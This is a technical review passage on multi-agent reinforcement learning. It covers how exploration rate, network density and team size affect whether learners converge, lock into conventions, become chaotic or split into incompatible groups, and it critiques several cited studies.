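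"Stability" in the theorem thus means only that learning has one resting point and reaches it. When a coordination game loses this property, the agents still settle, but the outcome depends on their history, which makes lock-in possible. More connections at the same exploration rate also make agents follow a convention more consistently. At T = 10, agents on the ring choose between actions with equal probability, while 100 fully connected agents follow their convention more than 99.9% of the time.

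Closeness to a Nash equilibrium is no better as a measure of coordination. Hussain and colleagues show that at a QRE no agent can gain more than

T × [ ln(largest x_i) − Σ_i x_i ln x_i ]

by changing its policy, with x_i taken from that agent's own policy. For an even mix the bracket is zero, because coin-tossing is itself one of the game's Nash equilibria.

Part of the apparent effect of scale arises because the example sums each agent's rewards over its neighbours. In a fully connected network of 100 agents, an agent can earn up to 99 per round, so a temperature of 10 is small relative to the rewards. If each agent instead receives the average over its neighbours, rewards are divided by d, the number of neighbours. The even mix then loses stability at T = ½ and the guarantee begins at T = 1, for any N and any network in which all agents have the same degree. An experiment that adds agents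 and lets each agent's total reward grow therefore also lowers the effective exploration rate, so its results may have little to do with the difficulty of coordinating many agents.

### Which outcome exploration removes

Exploration could in principle prevent lock-in by making an inferior convention impossible to sustain. Suppose a match on B now earns a reward of 1.2 and a match on A still earns 1. At low exploration rates, both conventions remain stable. The A convention disappears once T exceeds about 0.41d, which is 0.82 on a ring and about 41 among 100 fully connected agents. Just above this threshold, agents choose B about 93% of the time at the only remaining resting point.

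This is close to healthy stability, but the useful range is limited. By T = d, the share of B has fallen to about 55%, so the agents barely coordinate. A designer would also have to adjust T to the network's degree, because at T = 1 agents on a ring would leave the A convention, while 100 fully connected agents that add up their rewards would keep it.

Exploration can also remove the better outcome, as it does in the Stag Hunt. With the payoffs given earlier, two hunters can settle into mostly hunting stags only below T ≈ 0.32. Just above that, the only resting point has them hunting hares more than 99% of the time. In both games, exploration removes the outcome that is more vulnerable to a partner's mistakes, which is the worse convention in the two-convention game and the better outcome in the Stag Hunt.

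The same pattern limits what agents can gain by starting with a high exploration rate and slowly lowering it. As the rate falls, they follow the unique resting point to B in the two-convention game with unequal payoffs, and to hares in the Stag Hunt. If the conventions pay the same, the population stays near an even mix until T falls below d/2, and then small chance differences determine which convention it adopts.

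Hussain and colleagues propose a scheme of this kind. A central controller starts from exploration rates that guarantee convergence, then repeatedly lowers the rate of whichever agent could gain most by changing its policy, stopping when learning no longer converges. In 500 randomly generated games with 15 agents on a ring, the scheme generally brought the agents closer to a Nash equilibrium. It does not favour equilibria with higher rewards. In the two-convention game with equal payoffs, there would be nothing for it to improve, because the coin-tossing outcome is already an exact equilibrium.

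### Random networks

Few real systems form a perfect ring or connect every agent to every other. *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to networks with random connections. In the Erdős–Rényi model, each pair of agents is connected with the same probability p, so the expected degree is p(N − 1). The stochastic block model divides the agents into communities, with one connection probability within each community and another between communities.

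The extension assumes that every connected pair plays the same two-player game, with the two roles assigned in any way. Learning then converges to a unique QRE if T exceeds σ times the spectral norm of the network. For an Erdős–Rényi network, Leonte and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − ε this norm is no larger than

p(N − 1) + √[ 2p(1 − p)(N − 1) ln(2N/ε) ] + ⅔ ln(2N/ε)

The first term is the expected degree, and the other two allow for chance variation in the connections. If p stays fixed, each new agent adds to everyone's expected degree, and the bound grows roughly in proportion to N. The bound grows slowly if the expected degree stays fixed instead. With an expected degree of 5 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 19 for 100 agents and about 30 for a million.

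The bound is also cautious, since the allowance for chance in these figures is several times the expected degree. The simulations give a better idea of the actual boundary. Leonte and colleagues looked for the lowest exploration rate at which all 50 of their simulated runs converged. In one variant of rock-paper-scissors with a connection probability of 0.05, more than 150 agents still converged at exploration rates below 2. With a connection probability of 0.75, learning could fail with as few as 25 agents. The pattern was similar in a game that the theorem does not cover, where payoffs differed between pairs.

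Communities within one population can also need different amounts of exploration to settle. In networks of 200 agents divided into five communities, the sparsely connected communities settled at lower exploration rates than the dense ones. Leonte and colleagues suggest that giving communities different exploration rates could allow convergence with less exploration than their theorem requires. This approach would suit robot swarms, for example, where a designer can limit the number of neighbours by shortening the communication range. It would also let sparse communities stay closer to a Nash equilibrium, but the coin-tossing example shows that such an equilibrium is not necessarily good.

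### Chaos in games with many players

The concern that large groups of learners may never settle comes largely from *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018). To study what happens in a typical complicated game, they drew the payoffs at random. Each of p players has K actions (N in the original papers), and every joint action gives each player a payoff from a normal distribution. The payoffs stay fixed while the players learn. The correlation c between two players' payoffs controls how competitive or cooperative the game is. At c = 1 all players always receive the same payoff, and at c = −1/(p − 1), the lowest possible value, their payoffs always sum to zero.

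The players learn by experience-weighted attraction, a rule from behavioural economics that, in the version studied, amounts to the Q-learning dynamics. Its two parameters are how quickly players forget past payoffs and how strongly they favour better actions. The exploration rate T is the first divided by the second. Fast forgetting pulls players back to a mixed policy, while players with long memories accumulate past payoff differences between actions and react to them strongly.

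In examples with three players, 20 actions each and mildly opposed interests (c = −0.25), the players' policies settled to a fixed point at T = 2, repeated a complicated cycle at T = 0.76 and became chaotic at T = 0.74. At T = 0.2, the chaos was so severe that the probability of a single action could vary by a factor of up to 10²⁰ over time. Some runs with weakly aligned payoffs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, so someone running a short experiment could easily misclassify them.

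Sanders and colleagues found that the range of parameters for which learning reliably converges to a unique fixed point appears to vanish as the number of players, p, goes to infinity. They concluded that chaos and other behaviour that never settles may be the norm in complicated games with many players. The evidence for very large p comes from a calculation that assumes infinitely many actions, because simulation soon becomes impossible. A game with ten players and ten actions each already requires 100 billion random payoffs.

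Their result is compatible with the network theorems because every player's payoff in these games depends on every other player's action, so adding players also adds connections. It is also compatible with the finding that any positive exploration is enough when each pair of neighbours has exactly opposed interests. That finding does not cover games with three or more players in which payoffs sum to zero but two players can gain together at a third's expense.

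### Large coordination games and asymptotic extinction

*Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to players with aligned interests. In its random games, Q-learning has a single resting point above a critical exploration rate. Below that rate, the behaviour depends on the correlation between payoffs: competitive games become chaotic, games with uncorrelated payoffs occasionally cycle, and coordination games have many fixed points. Players in a coordination game therefore settle, but their starting policies determine which fixed point they reach, as in the two-convention example.

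The critical rate rises with the number of players and with the alignment of their payoffs. For many players it appears to approach

T_crit = (1 + c) √[ e(p − 1) ]

where e ≈ 2.718. With identical payoffs (c = 1), the critical rate is therefore about twice as high as in a zero-sum game with the same large number of players, for which c is close to zero.

This evidence varies in strength. An established theorem shows that any finite game has a unique resting point if exploration is high enough. The condition that locates the critical rate comes from a statistical physics calculation for infinitely many actions. The formula above has even weaker support for coordination games, because Chan and colleagues inferred it from how the calculated curves line up as p grows, without proving it.

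Chan and colleagues compared the calculation with simulations of two players with 50 actions, three players with 12 and five players with 4. For each setting they generated 40 games, ran each from 100 random starting policies, and counted the outcome as unique if all the runs ended close together. The simulated boundary roughly followed the calculated one. The calculation tended to overestimate the critical rate, especially near c = 0, which they attribute to the limited number of actions. Random starts can also miss an outcome that very few starting policies lead to.

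The units of T matter even more here than in the network example. If all players choose fairly evenly among K actions, each player's reward averages over K^(p−1) combinations of the others' actions, so the differences between its own actions' average rewards shrink as p grows. Both groups of researchers therefore rescale T to match. Dividing the reported value by √(K^(p−1)) gives the equivalent temperature for unscaled payoffs. With ten actions and identical payoffs, the formula then gives a critical temperature of about 0.07 for five players and 0.0003 for ten. These figures are rough because the formula assumes many players and actions, but the critical temperature clearly rises with the number of players in rescaled units and falls in the original ones. The studies therefore don't show that adding players always calls for a higher temperature setting.

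The other main finding is asymptotic extinction. In a finite game, the softmax rule gives every action a positive probability, and these probabilities average 1/K across the K actions. Chan and colleagues calculate that in coordination games, as K grows, a fixed fraction of actions becomes ever rarer relative to this average and effectively vanishes in the limit. This fraction is between about 0.01% and 1% near the critical exploration rate. It falls rapidly at higher rates but, according to the theory, never reaches zero.

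The simulations support this only broadly, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. For two players with uncorrelated payoffs at T = 1.8, the theory predicts that 0.74% of actions go extinct, and a cluster of actions with almost no probability formed in the simulations as K increased. At T = 2.2, where the theory predicts no extinction for these payoffs, no such cluster appeared. For aligned payoffs above the critical rate, the predicted extinctions are too rare to check reliably. Puzzlingly, the calculation assigns zero probability to actions whose random payoff component lies above a cut-off, so the extinct actions are not simply the worst ones.

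If the effect is real, it could contribute to lock-in in a way the model leaves out. The model's players keep updating the values of actions they almost never choose. An independent learner that learns only from its own actions would hardly ever try an extinct action, so it could take a very long time to notice that the action had improved.

Chan and colleagues suggest the critical rate as a reasonable choice of T because it is the lowest rate that prevents players from ending up in a bad equilibrium by chance, though they note that other choices may be better. But in the two-convention game with equal payoffs, the only outcome at the critical rate is that each player picks a convention at random with equal probability. This is worse for everyone than settling on either convention, which a lower rate would allow.

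### Fast learners with aligned interests

The finding that aligned players settle while competing players become chaotic depends on players learning in small steps. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, prove that large steps can produce chaos even when interests are strongly aligned. Their agents form an infinite population and choose between two options, such as two roads, that get worse as a larger share of agents uses them. The agents learn by multiplicative weights, a rule that shifts probability towards the better option after every round. They may start with different policies and learn at different speeds.

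The mechanism is overshooting. If all agents are alike, and x is the share of agents on the first road, the update is

x ← x / [ x + (1 − x) exp( a(x − b) ) ]

where b is the share at which both roads cost the same and a is the effective learning rate. Take b = 0.6 and a = 20. If 70% of agents use the first road, it is slightly too crowded, and the next round's share drops to 24%. The road is then so empty that almost everyone returns to it a round later. A small learning rate would have brought the share smoothly to 60%. For b = 0.6, the balance becomes unstable once a exceeds about 8.3.

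Bielawski and colleagues show that each road's average use over time converges to its equilibrium value even when round-by-round behaviour is chaotic. Long-run averages alone would therefore make the system look balanced, although the agents do worse than they would at equilibrium. The game rewards agents for avoiding the crowd, so the result does not apply directly to conventions, where agents gain by joining it.

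The cost of a road grows with the number of agents using it, so the effective learning rate a is proportional to population size. Doubling the population doubles a, even if every agent keeps the same learning rule, and this alone can make a stable system chaotic. If costs depended only on the share of agents on each road, population size would have no such effect.

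## How simultaneous learning disrupts coordination in larger and denser teams

The convergence results above mostly concern one-step games. In tasks with many steps, non-stationarity also affects which states an agent's actions lead to. When other agents update their policies, the same action in the same state can have different consequences. In larger and denser teams, an agent has more of these changes to keep up with.

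### How other agents change what an action does

Agent i chooses only its own part of the joint action, a_i. Its environment therefore follows an effective transition kernel, which Yamaguchi writes as

P_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ P(s′ | s, a_i, a_−i) Π π_j(a_j | s)

The sum runs over every combination a_−i of the other agents' actions, and the product gives the probability of that combination under their current policies. The rules of the environment, P, stay the same, but the policies π_j change as the agents learn, so P_i changes over time. Yamaguchi calls this change "kernel drift".

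Suppose a robot can cross a junction only if none of the m robots around it enters at the same moment. If each enters independently with probability p, the crossing succeeds with probability (1 − p)^m. If the other robots' learning raises p from 10% to 20%, the chance of crossing falls from 90% to 80% with one neighbour, from 35% to 11% with ten, and from 4% to 0.1% with thirty. The drop in percentage points is largest at moderate crowding, because in a dense crowd the crossing almost always fails even before the neighbours learn. Only nearby robots affect the crossing, so adding robots at the far end of the warehouse makes no difference.

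Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, separate the shift in an agent's transitions into a part caused by its own update and a part caused by everyone else's. They replace the old policies with the new ones one agent at a time, so the total shift is a sum of N single-agent shifts. From this they derive a lower bound on how much a simultaneous update improves an agent's expected return:

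1/(1 − γ) × [ Σ U_j − 2Nγξα/(1 − γ) ]

Here U_j is the gain from agent j's update, as estimated from the old data, ξ limits how much better or worse than average any action can be, and α is the sum of the changes in all N policies. If every agent changes its policy by the same amount, α grows in proportion to N and the penalty in proportion to N², so doubling the team quadruples the penalty. This suggests that agents in larger teams should learn in smaller steps.

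The bound is a weak guarantee because the predicted gains can total at most 2ξα, and the penalty exceeds this whenever Nγ is larger than 1 − γ. At γ = 0.95, that is true even for a single agent, however small the step. The experiments with IPPO and MAPPO are better evidence. Both algorithms clip each update to limit how far it can change an action's probability, and the right clipping range depended strongly on the number of agents.

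Kernel drift is not the only problem that grows with the team. When agents share one reward, each agent's learning signal also contains the random choices of all the others, even if nobody's policy is changing. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give the approximate variance of an agent's estimated policy gradient, the direction in which it should adjust its policy, as

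σ²_self + (N − 1) σ²_others

If the two variances are equal, an agent in a team of 100 needs about 100 times as much data as a lone agent to get an equally precise estimate. Yang and Liu reduce this noise with an engineering model of the system, such as a queueing model that gives the ideal load on each server. Each agent then learns partly from whether its own action moved the system towards that ideal. In cloud scheduling and power dispatch, training converged within 10 episodes on average with up to 1,500 agents. The method works only if such a model is available and moving towards its ideal improves the reward.

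### Why replayed experience goes stale

Deep Q-learning usually relies on experience replay. The agent stores past transitions in a buffer and trains on random samples from it, which lets it use each experience several times. This works for a single agent because an old transition still accurately shows what an action does. With several learners, an old transition shows what the action did when the other agents followed their old policies.

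In the junction example with ten neighbours, a buffer with equal amounts of old and new data would show a 23% success rate, although the robot's current chance of success is 11%. Newer data gradually replace the old, but the neighbours may change again in the meantime. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) observes that independent Q-learners can often cope without replay if they can gradually track one another's policies. A replay buffer makes this tracking much harder by "constantly confusing the agent with obsolete experience".

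Earlier researchers either kept the replay buffer short or turned replay off. Both remedies reduce staleness but, as *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out, make learning less data-efficient. A more data-efficient remedy is to store a "fingerprint" with each transition, which records some information about the other agents' policies at the time. The agent can then learn that the same action can have different results early and late in its partners' training. The review also describes concurrent replay, in which all agents train on experiences from the same period, so that at least their memories match.

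### Yamaguchi's map of success and failure

Yamaguchi ran the most systematic test of how these problems depend on scale and density. Agents move around a square grid and try to reach a single goal. At each step an agent stays put or moves up, down, left or right, with a penalty of 0.005, and it earns 1 on arrival. The grids have sides of 8, 16, 24 or 32 cells, and the five densities range from 0.03125 to 0.5 agents per cell. The test covers 19 conditions, leaving out the largest and densest combination because of the computation it requires. Each condition has 50 random seeds and up to 1,500 training episodes, with at most 8L steps per episode on a grid of side L.

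The agents learn by Double DQN, a form of deep Q-learning in which one neural network picks the next action and a slower-changing copy estimates its value. All agents share the same network and replay buffer, but each agent's observation includes an identifier so that they can behave differently. The identifier is a list of N digits with a 1 in the agent's position and 0 elsewhere.

Two measures place each condition on the map. The cooperative success rate is the share of evaluation episodes in which every agent reaches the goal. The stability index is

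S = 1 − v / v_max

where v is the variance of the temporal-difference errors during training and v_max is the largest such variance in any condition. Yamaguchi treats a low S as a sign of strong kernel drift.

The resulting map has three regimes, separated by two "instability ridges". On small, sparse grids, both measures are high and learning settles into coordinated behaviour. In a fragile region, coordination repeatedly forms and collapses. On larger or more crowded grids, agents end up jammed or disordered, and their success rate is near zero.

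On the 24 × 24 grid, the type of failure appears to change with density. The table compares the variance of the temporal-difference errors with the variance of the gradients, which measures how erratically the network's weights change.

| Density | Agents | Error variance | Gradient variance | Yamaguchi's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03125 | 18 | Stays high | Rises gradually | Fragile, oscillating coordination |
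| 0.0625 | 36 | Grows throughout | Rises later | Drift prevents convergence |
| 0.125 | 72 | Levels off early | Levels off early | Early lock-in to incomplete patterns |
| 0.25 and above | 144 or more | Weakens | Diverges late in training | Jamming or disorder |

If this interpretation is right, both failures in this report appear in one system, with lock-in at one density and something like fragmentation at higher densities. But the curves only show whether learning has settled, not whether the 72 agents would leave their pattern for a better one or whether the behaviours of the 144 agents conflict.

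### What the map measures

The success rate depends on N by construction, because an episode fails if even one agent doesn't reach the goal. Suppose each agent independently reaches the goal 95% of the time. The table gives the number of agents in each condition and, in brackets, the percentage of episodes in which all of them would arrive, calculated from this assumption.

| Density | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 | 24 × 24 | 32 × 32 |
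|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03125 | 2 (90%) | 8 (66%) | 18 (40%) | 32 (19%) |
| 0.0625 | 4 (81%) | 16 (44%) | 36 (16%) | 64 (4%) |
| 0.125 | 8 (66%) | 32 (19%) | 72 (2%) | 128 (0.1%) |
| 0.25 | 16 (44%) | 64 (4%) | 144 (0.06%) | 256 (0.0002%) |
| 0.5 | 32 (19%) | 128 (0.1%) | 288 (0.00004%) | Not run |

Agents that never affect one another would thus produce much the same map, with high success on small, sparse grids and almost none elsewhere. Yamaguchi also reports that "effective throughput", which is density multiplied by the success rate, peaks at a density that depends on the grid size. Such agents would reproduce this pattern too, because throughput in the calculation above always peaks at about 20 agents, which is a lower density on a larger grid.

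The design would allow a better test, because several conditions have the same number of agents on different grids. For example, 32 agents are placed on the 8 × 8 grid at the highest density, the 16 × 16 grid at a medium density, and the 32 × 32 grid at the lowest. Any difference in success between these three could not come from N alone. In one comparison from the study with nearly equal numbers of agents, coordination improved smoothly with 16 agents on the 16 × 16 grid but kept collapsing and recovering with 18 agents on the 24 × 24 grid. Something other than N probably matters here, but it need not be kernel drift. The number of cells grows with L² and the time limit only with L, so an agent has one step per cell on the smallest grid and a quarter of a step per cell on the largest. Even a lone agent would find the goal less often on a large grid, and the study has no single-agent runs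 for comparison.

The boundaries between regimes are also partly a product of the method. Yamaguchi sets the thresholds for high success and high stability at the 60th percentile of the same 19 conditions, so, barring ties, eight conditions will always count as high on each measure, even if all 19 teams do well or all do badly. The fragile region consists of the conditions within 0.4 of the point where the two thresholds meet. Because the region extends to both sides of this point, a gradual decline that passes through the point will cross one boundary entering the region and another leaving it. One would therefore expect two ridges even without a sharp transition.

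The stability index is even harder to interpret. An agent that never reaches the goal receives −0.005 at every step, so its Q-values settle near −0.1 and its errors almost disappear. Low error variance can therefore mean that an agent has learned the task or that it has never reached the goal. According to the appendix, error variance on the two larger grids is small and often nearly flat, especially in the jammed regime. This should give a high S, but the main text describes S as low there. On the 24 × 24 grid, S even peaks at densities of about 0.06 to 0.08, where Yamaguchi locates the instability ridge.

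A further problem is the rule that ends an episode once the team's total reward reaches 0.8N. With two or four agents, the total cannot reach the threshold until everyone arrives. With eight, the threshold is 6.4, and seven quick arrivals are enough to pass it. On the 8 × 8 grid, where a direct route takes about five steps on average, a skilled team of eight would usually end the episode before its last member arrived. This would not happen to slow teams, because once agents have been penalized for more than 40 steps each on average, the total cannot reach the threshold even if every agent arrives. The paper does not state whether the rule also applied during evaluation. If it did, the evaluation would have counted some good performances by larger teams as failures. In training, the rule would at least have cut short the experience of agents that start far from the goal.

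Stale replay is a less likely cause of the large teams' failures. The buffer holds 100,000 transitions. If each agent adds one per step, two agents on the smallest grid need about 780 full-length episodes to fill it, while 256 agents on the largest grid need only one and a half. The smallest teams, which coordinated best, therefore have the oldest experience in their buffers.

Yamaguchi also argues that coordination requires synchronisation, because teams had high rates of joint arrival only when their agents' arrival times were close together. But the task gives no extra reward for arriving together. Agents that all take short routes will arrive at similar times anyway, so both measures may only reflect how well the agents have learned to find the goal.

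The study establishes that, under a fixed training budget, whole teams reach the goal less often on larger and more crowded grids, but not that kernel drift causes the decline or that the decline is a phase transition.

### Shared networks and agent identifiers

The study's agents act separately but share a network. Each update to that network uses pooled experience and can change the behaviour of all the agents, so they are not independent learners in the sense used here, although the study describes them as independent.

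Agents often share one neural network, a practice called parameter sharing, because it is efficient. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) notes that sharing effectively multiplies the training data by the number of matching agents and can make training faster and more stable. But agents with the same network and the same observation behave identically, which is a problem when a task needs different roles. Adding identifiers to the input lets one network treat agents differently. *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) explains that identifiers make training on a given railway network much more stable, but also fix the input size to the number of agents, N, so a policy trained with 50 agents cannot run with 60. In Yamaguchi's experiment, the neural network's input grows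 with the team, by 2 digits in the smallest condition and 288 in the largest.

Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, offer a compromise that does not rely on identifiers. They split each weight matrix of the shared network into directions and their strengths. All agents share the directions, but each learns its own mask over the strengths. Kim and colleagues report competitive results on three benchmarks, with lower resource use than other ways of making agents differ.

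To test what causes the regimes, Yamaguchi removed the identifiers and repeated the experiment on the two smaller grids with 25 seeds. Error variance stayed low, success was flat across densities, and no coordinated regime appeared. Gradients were often several times larger than before. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents cause kernel drift, and that the drift vanishes without them.

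This conclusion depends on a change of definition. In the main text, drift is a change in an agent's kernel over time, while the appendix measures how far the kernel differs from an average across agents. Identical agents have identical kernels, so this difference is zero. But the kernel they share still changes whenever their shared policy does. If all the robots at the junction raise p from 10% to 20% together, each one's chance of crossing falls from 35% to 11%.

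The ablation shows that error variance can be low without coordination, which is another reason to doubt S as a measure of healthy stability. It is also odd that even two agents need identifiers to walk to a goal they can both use. Perhaps the identifier also tells the network which agent on the grid it is controlling. Yamaguchi does not describe the observations in enough detail to rule this out.

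### A density transition with a fixed number of agents

*Emergent interactions lead to collective frustration in robotic matter* (Bektas, Alsina and Rulands, 2025) provides better evidence for an effect of density. Each simulation has 200 agents, called particles, on a one-dimensional ring, and the ring's length sets the density. Each particle has its own neural networks and learns only from its own experience. It sees the 21 sites around it and hops left or right. It receives a reward of 1 for hopping to an empty site and −100 for hopping to an occupied one, so its average reward is positive only if fewer than about one hop in a hundred ends in a collision.

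At densities below 0.3, all the particles in a run came to move in the same direction, and at a density of 0.1 their average reward rose almost to the optimum. At 0.3 and above, they split into two groups that moved in opposite directions. The groups were more equal in size than expected by chance (p = 0.003), although nothing in the reward favours an even split. At high density, average reward rose at first, then fell at about the time the groups formed. The split persisted even in runs of up to five million episodes.

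The particles ended up both fragmented and locked in. Bektas and colleagues call this frustration and attribute it to how particles avoid repeated collisions. A particle that moves at a different speed from those around it spends less time close to any one neighbour, so it is less likely to collide several times in a row. In a dense ring, this pushes particles away from the average velocity until half are moving in each direction and all of them face oncoming traffic. Each particle improves its own reward without learning what happens when all the others do the same.

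To test this explanation, they built a simpler model without learning, in which a force that grows with density pushes each particle's velocity v away from the local average u, in proportion to 1/(v − u)². The model reproduced the common direction at low density and the even split at high density, with an abrupt change at a density of about 0.25. Because they based the forces on what they had seen in the learning simulations, the model shows that such forces are sufficient, but other causes are possible. In both versions, particles kept their velocities for much longer near the transition, which is typical of a phase transition. A fuller test with learning particles would have required too much computation.

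This design avoids the main weaknesses of the grid study. The number of agents never changes, the learners are separate, and average reward does not automatically fall as a team grows. However, its threshold does not carry over to other systems. The change occurs roughly where the number of particles times the distance over which they repel each other equals the length of the ring. Robots that have a longer reach or move in two dimensions would hit this point at a different density.

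### Learning slowly enough to keep up

Other agents' learning matters less if it is slow compared with everything else that happens. Geng, Barfuss and Chen (2026) analyze this for large populations on a network in *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*. Each connected pair plays a game with several states, and the pair's actions influence which state comes next.

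Tracking every agent quickly becomes impossible, so the theory uses the distribution of Q-values and game states across connected pairs. A pair's future depends on its neighbours, whose future depends on their own neighbours, and so on. The pair approximation, a technique from statistical physics, ends this chain by assuming that an agent's neighbours are enough to predict who their own neighbours are likely to be.

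In the resulting equations, game states change at a rate that does not depend on the learning rate α, Q-values move at a rate proportional to α, and random fluctuations in the Q-values spread at a rate proportional to α². When α is small, the states reach their long-run frequencies before the policies have noticeably changed. Each agent then learns in an almost stationary environment, whose kernel drifts slowly enough for the agent to follow.

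Geng and colleagues tested this with 100 agents on a lattice playing a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation tended to lead to a prosperous state and defection to a degraded one. With slow learning (α = 0.001), the simulations closely matched the theory, and the agents learned to cooperate fully because they valued future rewards enough. Cooperation did not emerge when both states had equally poor payoffs. Slow learning thus makes the outcome predictable, but not necessarily good, since that depends on the game.

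In this model, agents with more neighbours converged faster because an agent with k neighbours averages its errors over k games before each update, much like training on a batch of k samples. In a team with a shared reward, by contrast, each additional agent adds noise. Whether a larger group makes learning harder therefore depends partly on whether an agent receives many separate signals that it can average or one signal that mixes everyone's actions. The theory does not cover crowding, where extra neighbours also get in the way, or the replay buffers and neural networks used in the grid study.

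### Taking the number of agents out of the problem

If agents are nearly interchangeable, the number of agents in each state matters, but their identities don't. Mean-field methods therefore replace the full list of agents with the share in each combination of state and action. With two states and two actions, each agent has four possible combinations, so a full table for 1,000 agents would need about 4^1000 entries, while a mean-field table needs on the order of 1,000⁴, or a trillion.

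*Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) reduces this further by sampling. The system has one global agent, such as a dispatcher, and n local agents. The algorithm first learns a policy for a small system with k local agents. In the full system, the global agent draws k local agents at random at each step and acts as if they were the whole population. Each local agent does the same with k − 1 others. With k = 10, the table in the example shrinks to about 10,000 entries, regardless of n.

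Sampling only k agents reduces the reward by at most order 1/√k, apart from logarithmic factors. As in an opinion poll, the error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. Halving the error takes about four times as many sampled agents.

The bound is a better guide to how the error shrinks than to its size. For example, with two states and two actions per local agent, two actions for the global agent, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9, no policy can lose more than 10. Yet when the global agent samples k = 100 agents from a very large population, the published formula allows a loss of about 33. Guaranteeing a loss below 1 would require sampling more than 200,000 agents. The actual loss may be far smaller, and performance improved steadily as k rose in Anand and colleagues' experiments.

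The method also requires local agents to be nearly identical, although it can handle a modest number of types by treating an agent's type as part of its state. *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes this assumption by weighting each agent's sample with a graphon, a function that describes how strongly any two agents interact. In the original model, local agents affect one another only through the global agent, so they cannot block each other as robots at a junction do. The reward is also an average over local agents, which a sample can estimate well. A sample is much less useful when every agent has to succeed. If one agent out of 256 has not reached the goal, a random sample of 16 will miss it 94% of the time.

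*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) studies a stricter case in which the global agent can observe only k local agents at a time, and local agents see only themselves and the global agent. The global agent and the local agents take turns updating their policies. Each side keeps its policy fixed while the other learns, which removes kernel drift within each turn. The process converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, again with an error of order 1/√k. As in the climbing game, that equilibrium need not be the best one.

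## How a population splits into incompatible conventions

Averages such as those in mean-field methods can hide a split. If half of the agents always choose A and the other half always choose B, the average behaviour is the same as if every agent tossed a fair coin. But an independent learner learns from its own partners, not from the average, so if partners differ across the population, different conventions can form in different parts of it.

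Suppose agents form a ring and each interacts with the five nearest agents on either side. By chance, convention A gains a small majority in one stretch and convention B in another. Agents inside each stretch mostly meet others who favor the same convention, and their rewards strengthen this preference until the ring consists of two camps. Only the five agents on each side of a border meet the other camp. With 100 agents and two borders, 30 of the 500 connected pairs disagree, so 94% of meetings still succeed. With 1,000 agents and two borders, 99.4% succeed. A split therefore becomes harder to detect from the average reward as the population grows.

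### Two communities

A simpler case shows when a split can last. The calculation applies the softmax equations for networks to a new example and is not a published result. Each agent has eight neighbours in its own community and two in the other. Members of a community behave alike, and each match gives a reward of 1. Let m be a community's lean towards A, the probability that a member chooses A minus the probability that it chooses B. It ranges from −1 (always B) to 1 (always A), and is 0 when both choices are equally likely.

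Against a neighbour with lean m, choosing A earns m more than choosing B. An agent in the first community therefore earns 8m₁ + 2m₂ more from A than from B, and the softmax rule converts this gap into a lean of

m₁ = tanh[ (4m₁ + m₂) / T ]

The second community follows the same equation with m₁ and m₂ exchanged. In a consensus both communities have the same lean, so m = tanh(5m/T). In a split they have opposite leans, so m = tanh(3m/T), because the two outside neighbours favour the other convention. A consensus can exist below T = 5 and a split below T = 3.

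A split can exist but be unstable. If both communities shift slightly towards A, the next round of learning multiplies this shift by 5(1 − m²)/T. The shift dies out if this factor is below 1, but if the factor is above 1, the shift grows until the community that favoured B switches to A. The factor reaches 1 at T ≈ 2.4, where agents choose their own community's convention 86% of the time.

| Exploration rate | Stable outcomes |
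|---|---|
| Above 5 | No coordination |
| About 2.4 to 5 | Consensus only |
| Below about 2.4 | Consensus or a split |

Low exploration thus preserves either outcome, and which one the agents reach depends on their history. At T = 1, a lean that both communities share grows at first twice as fast as a difference between them. If the first community starts with a lean of 1% towards A and the second with 0.6% towards B, the shared lean soon catches up with the difference, and the second community shifts towards A before its own convention has formed. In this model, communities that start learning together while choosing almost at random will therefore usually agree. Communities that learn separately and meet later begin with a split, and at T = 1 they keep it. Two robot fleets trained by different operators are more likely to be in this second situation.

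The amount of contact matters a great deal. If every agent has ten neighbours, the highest exploration rate at which a split is stable depends on how many of them are outsiders:

| Neighbours in the other community | Split stable below |
|---|---|
| 1 | T = 3.6 |
| 2 | T = 2.4 |
| 3 | T = 1.3 |
| 4 | T = 0.5 |
| 5 | Never |

These thresholds depend on degree, not on the number of agents. An agent with 16 neighbours inside its group and 4 outside could sustain a split up to T ≈ 4.7 if it sums its rewards rather than averaging them.

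### Agents that can meet anyone

The classic experiments on conventions did not allow for separate communities. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, drew pairs of agents at random from the whole population. Each agent received a reward of 1 for a match and -1 for a mismatch. Agents followed the "highest cumulative reward" rule, switching whenever the other action had earned them more in total over the period they remembered.

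They proved that if the agents keep meeting for long enough, this rule leads to a single convention with a probability as close to one as desired, and that the agents then never leave it. They also proved that with n agents, no rule that relies only on an agent's own experience can guarantee a convention in fewer than the order of n log n meetings. This is because every agent that starts with the losing action has to take part in at least one meeting before it can change, and random pairing takes a long time to reach the last few.

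In each trial, 100 agents had 800 meetings, or 16 each on average. In 3,010 of 4,000 trials, more than 85% of the agents agreed on a convention by the end. The number of such trials rose to 3,298 when agents erased their memory after each switch, because old results become outdated, as they do in a replay buffer. The number of possible conventions had to more than quadruple to halve the number of successful trials.

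The fragmentation in the unsuccessful trials would not have lasted. Nothing separated the two groups, so by the theorem more meetings would have led them to a shared convention.

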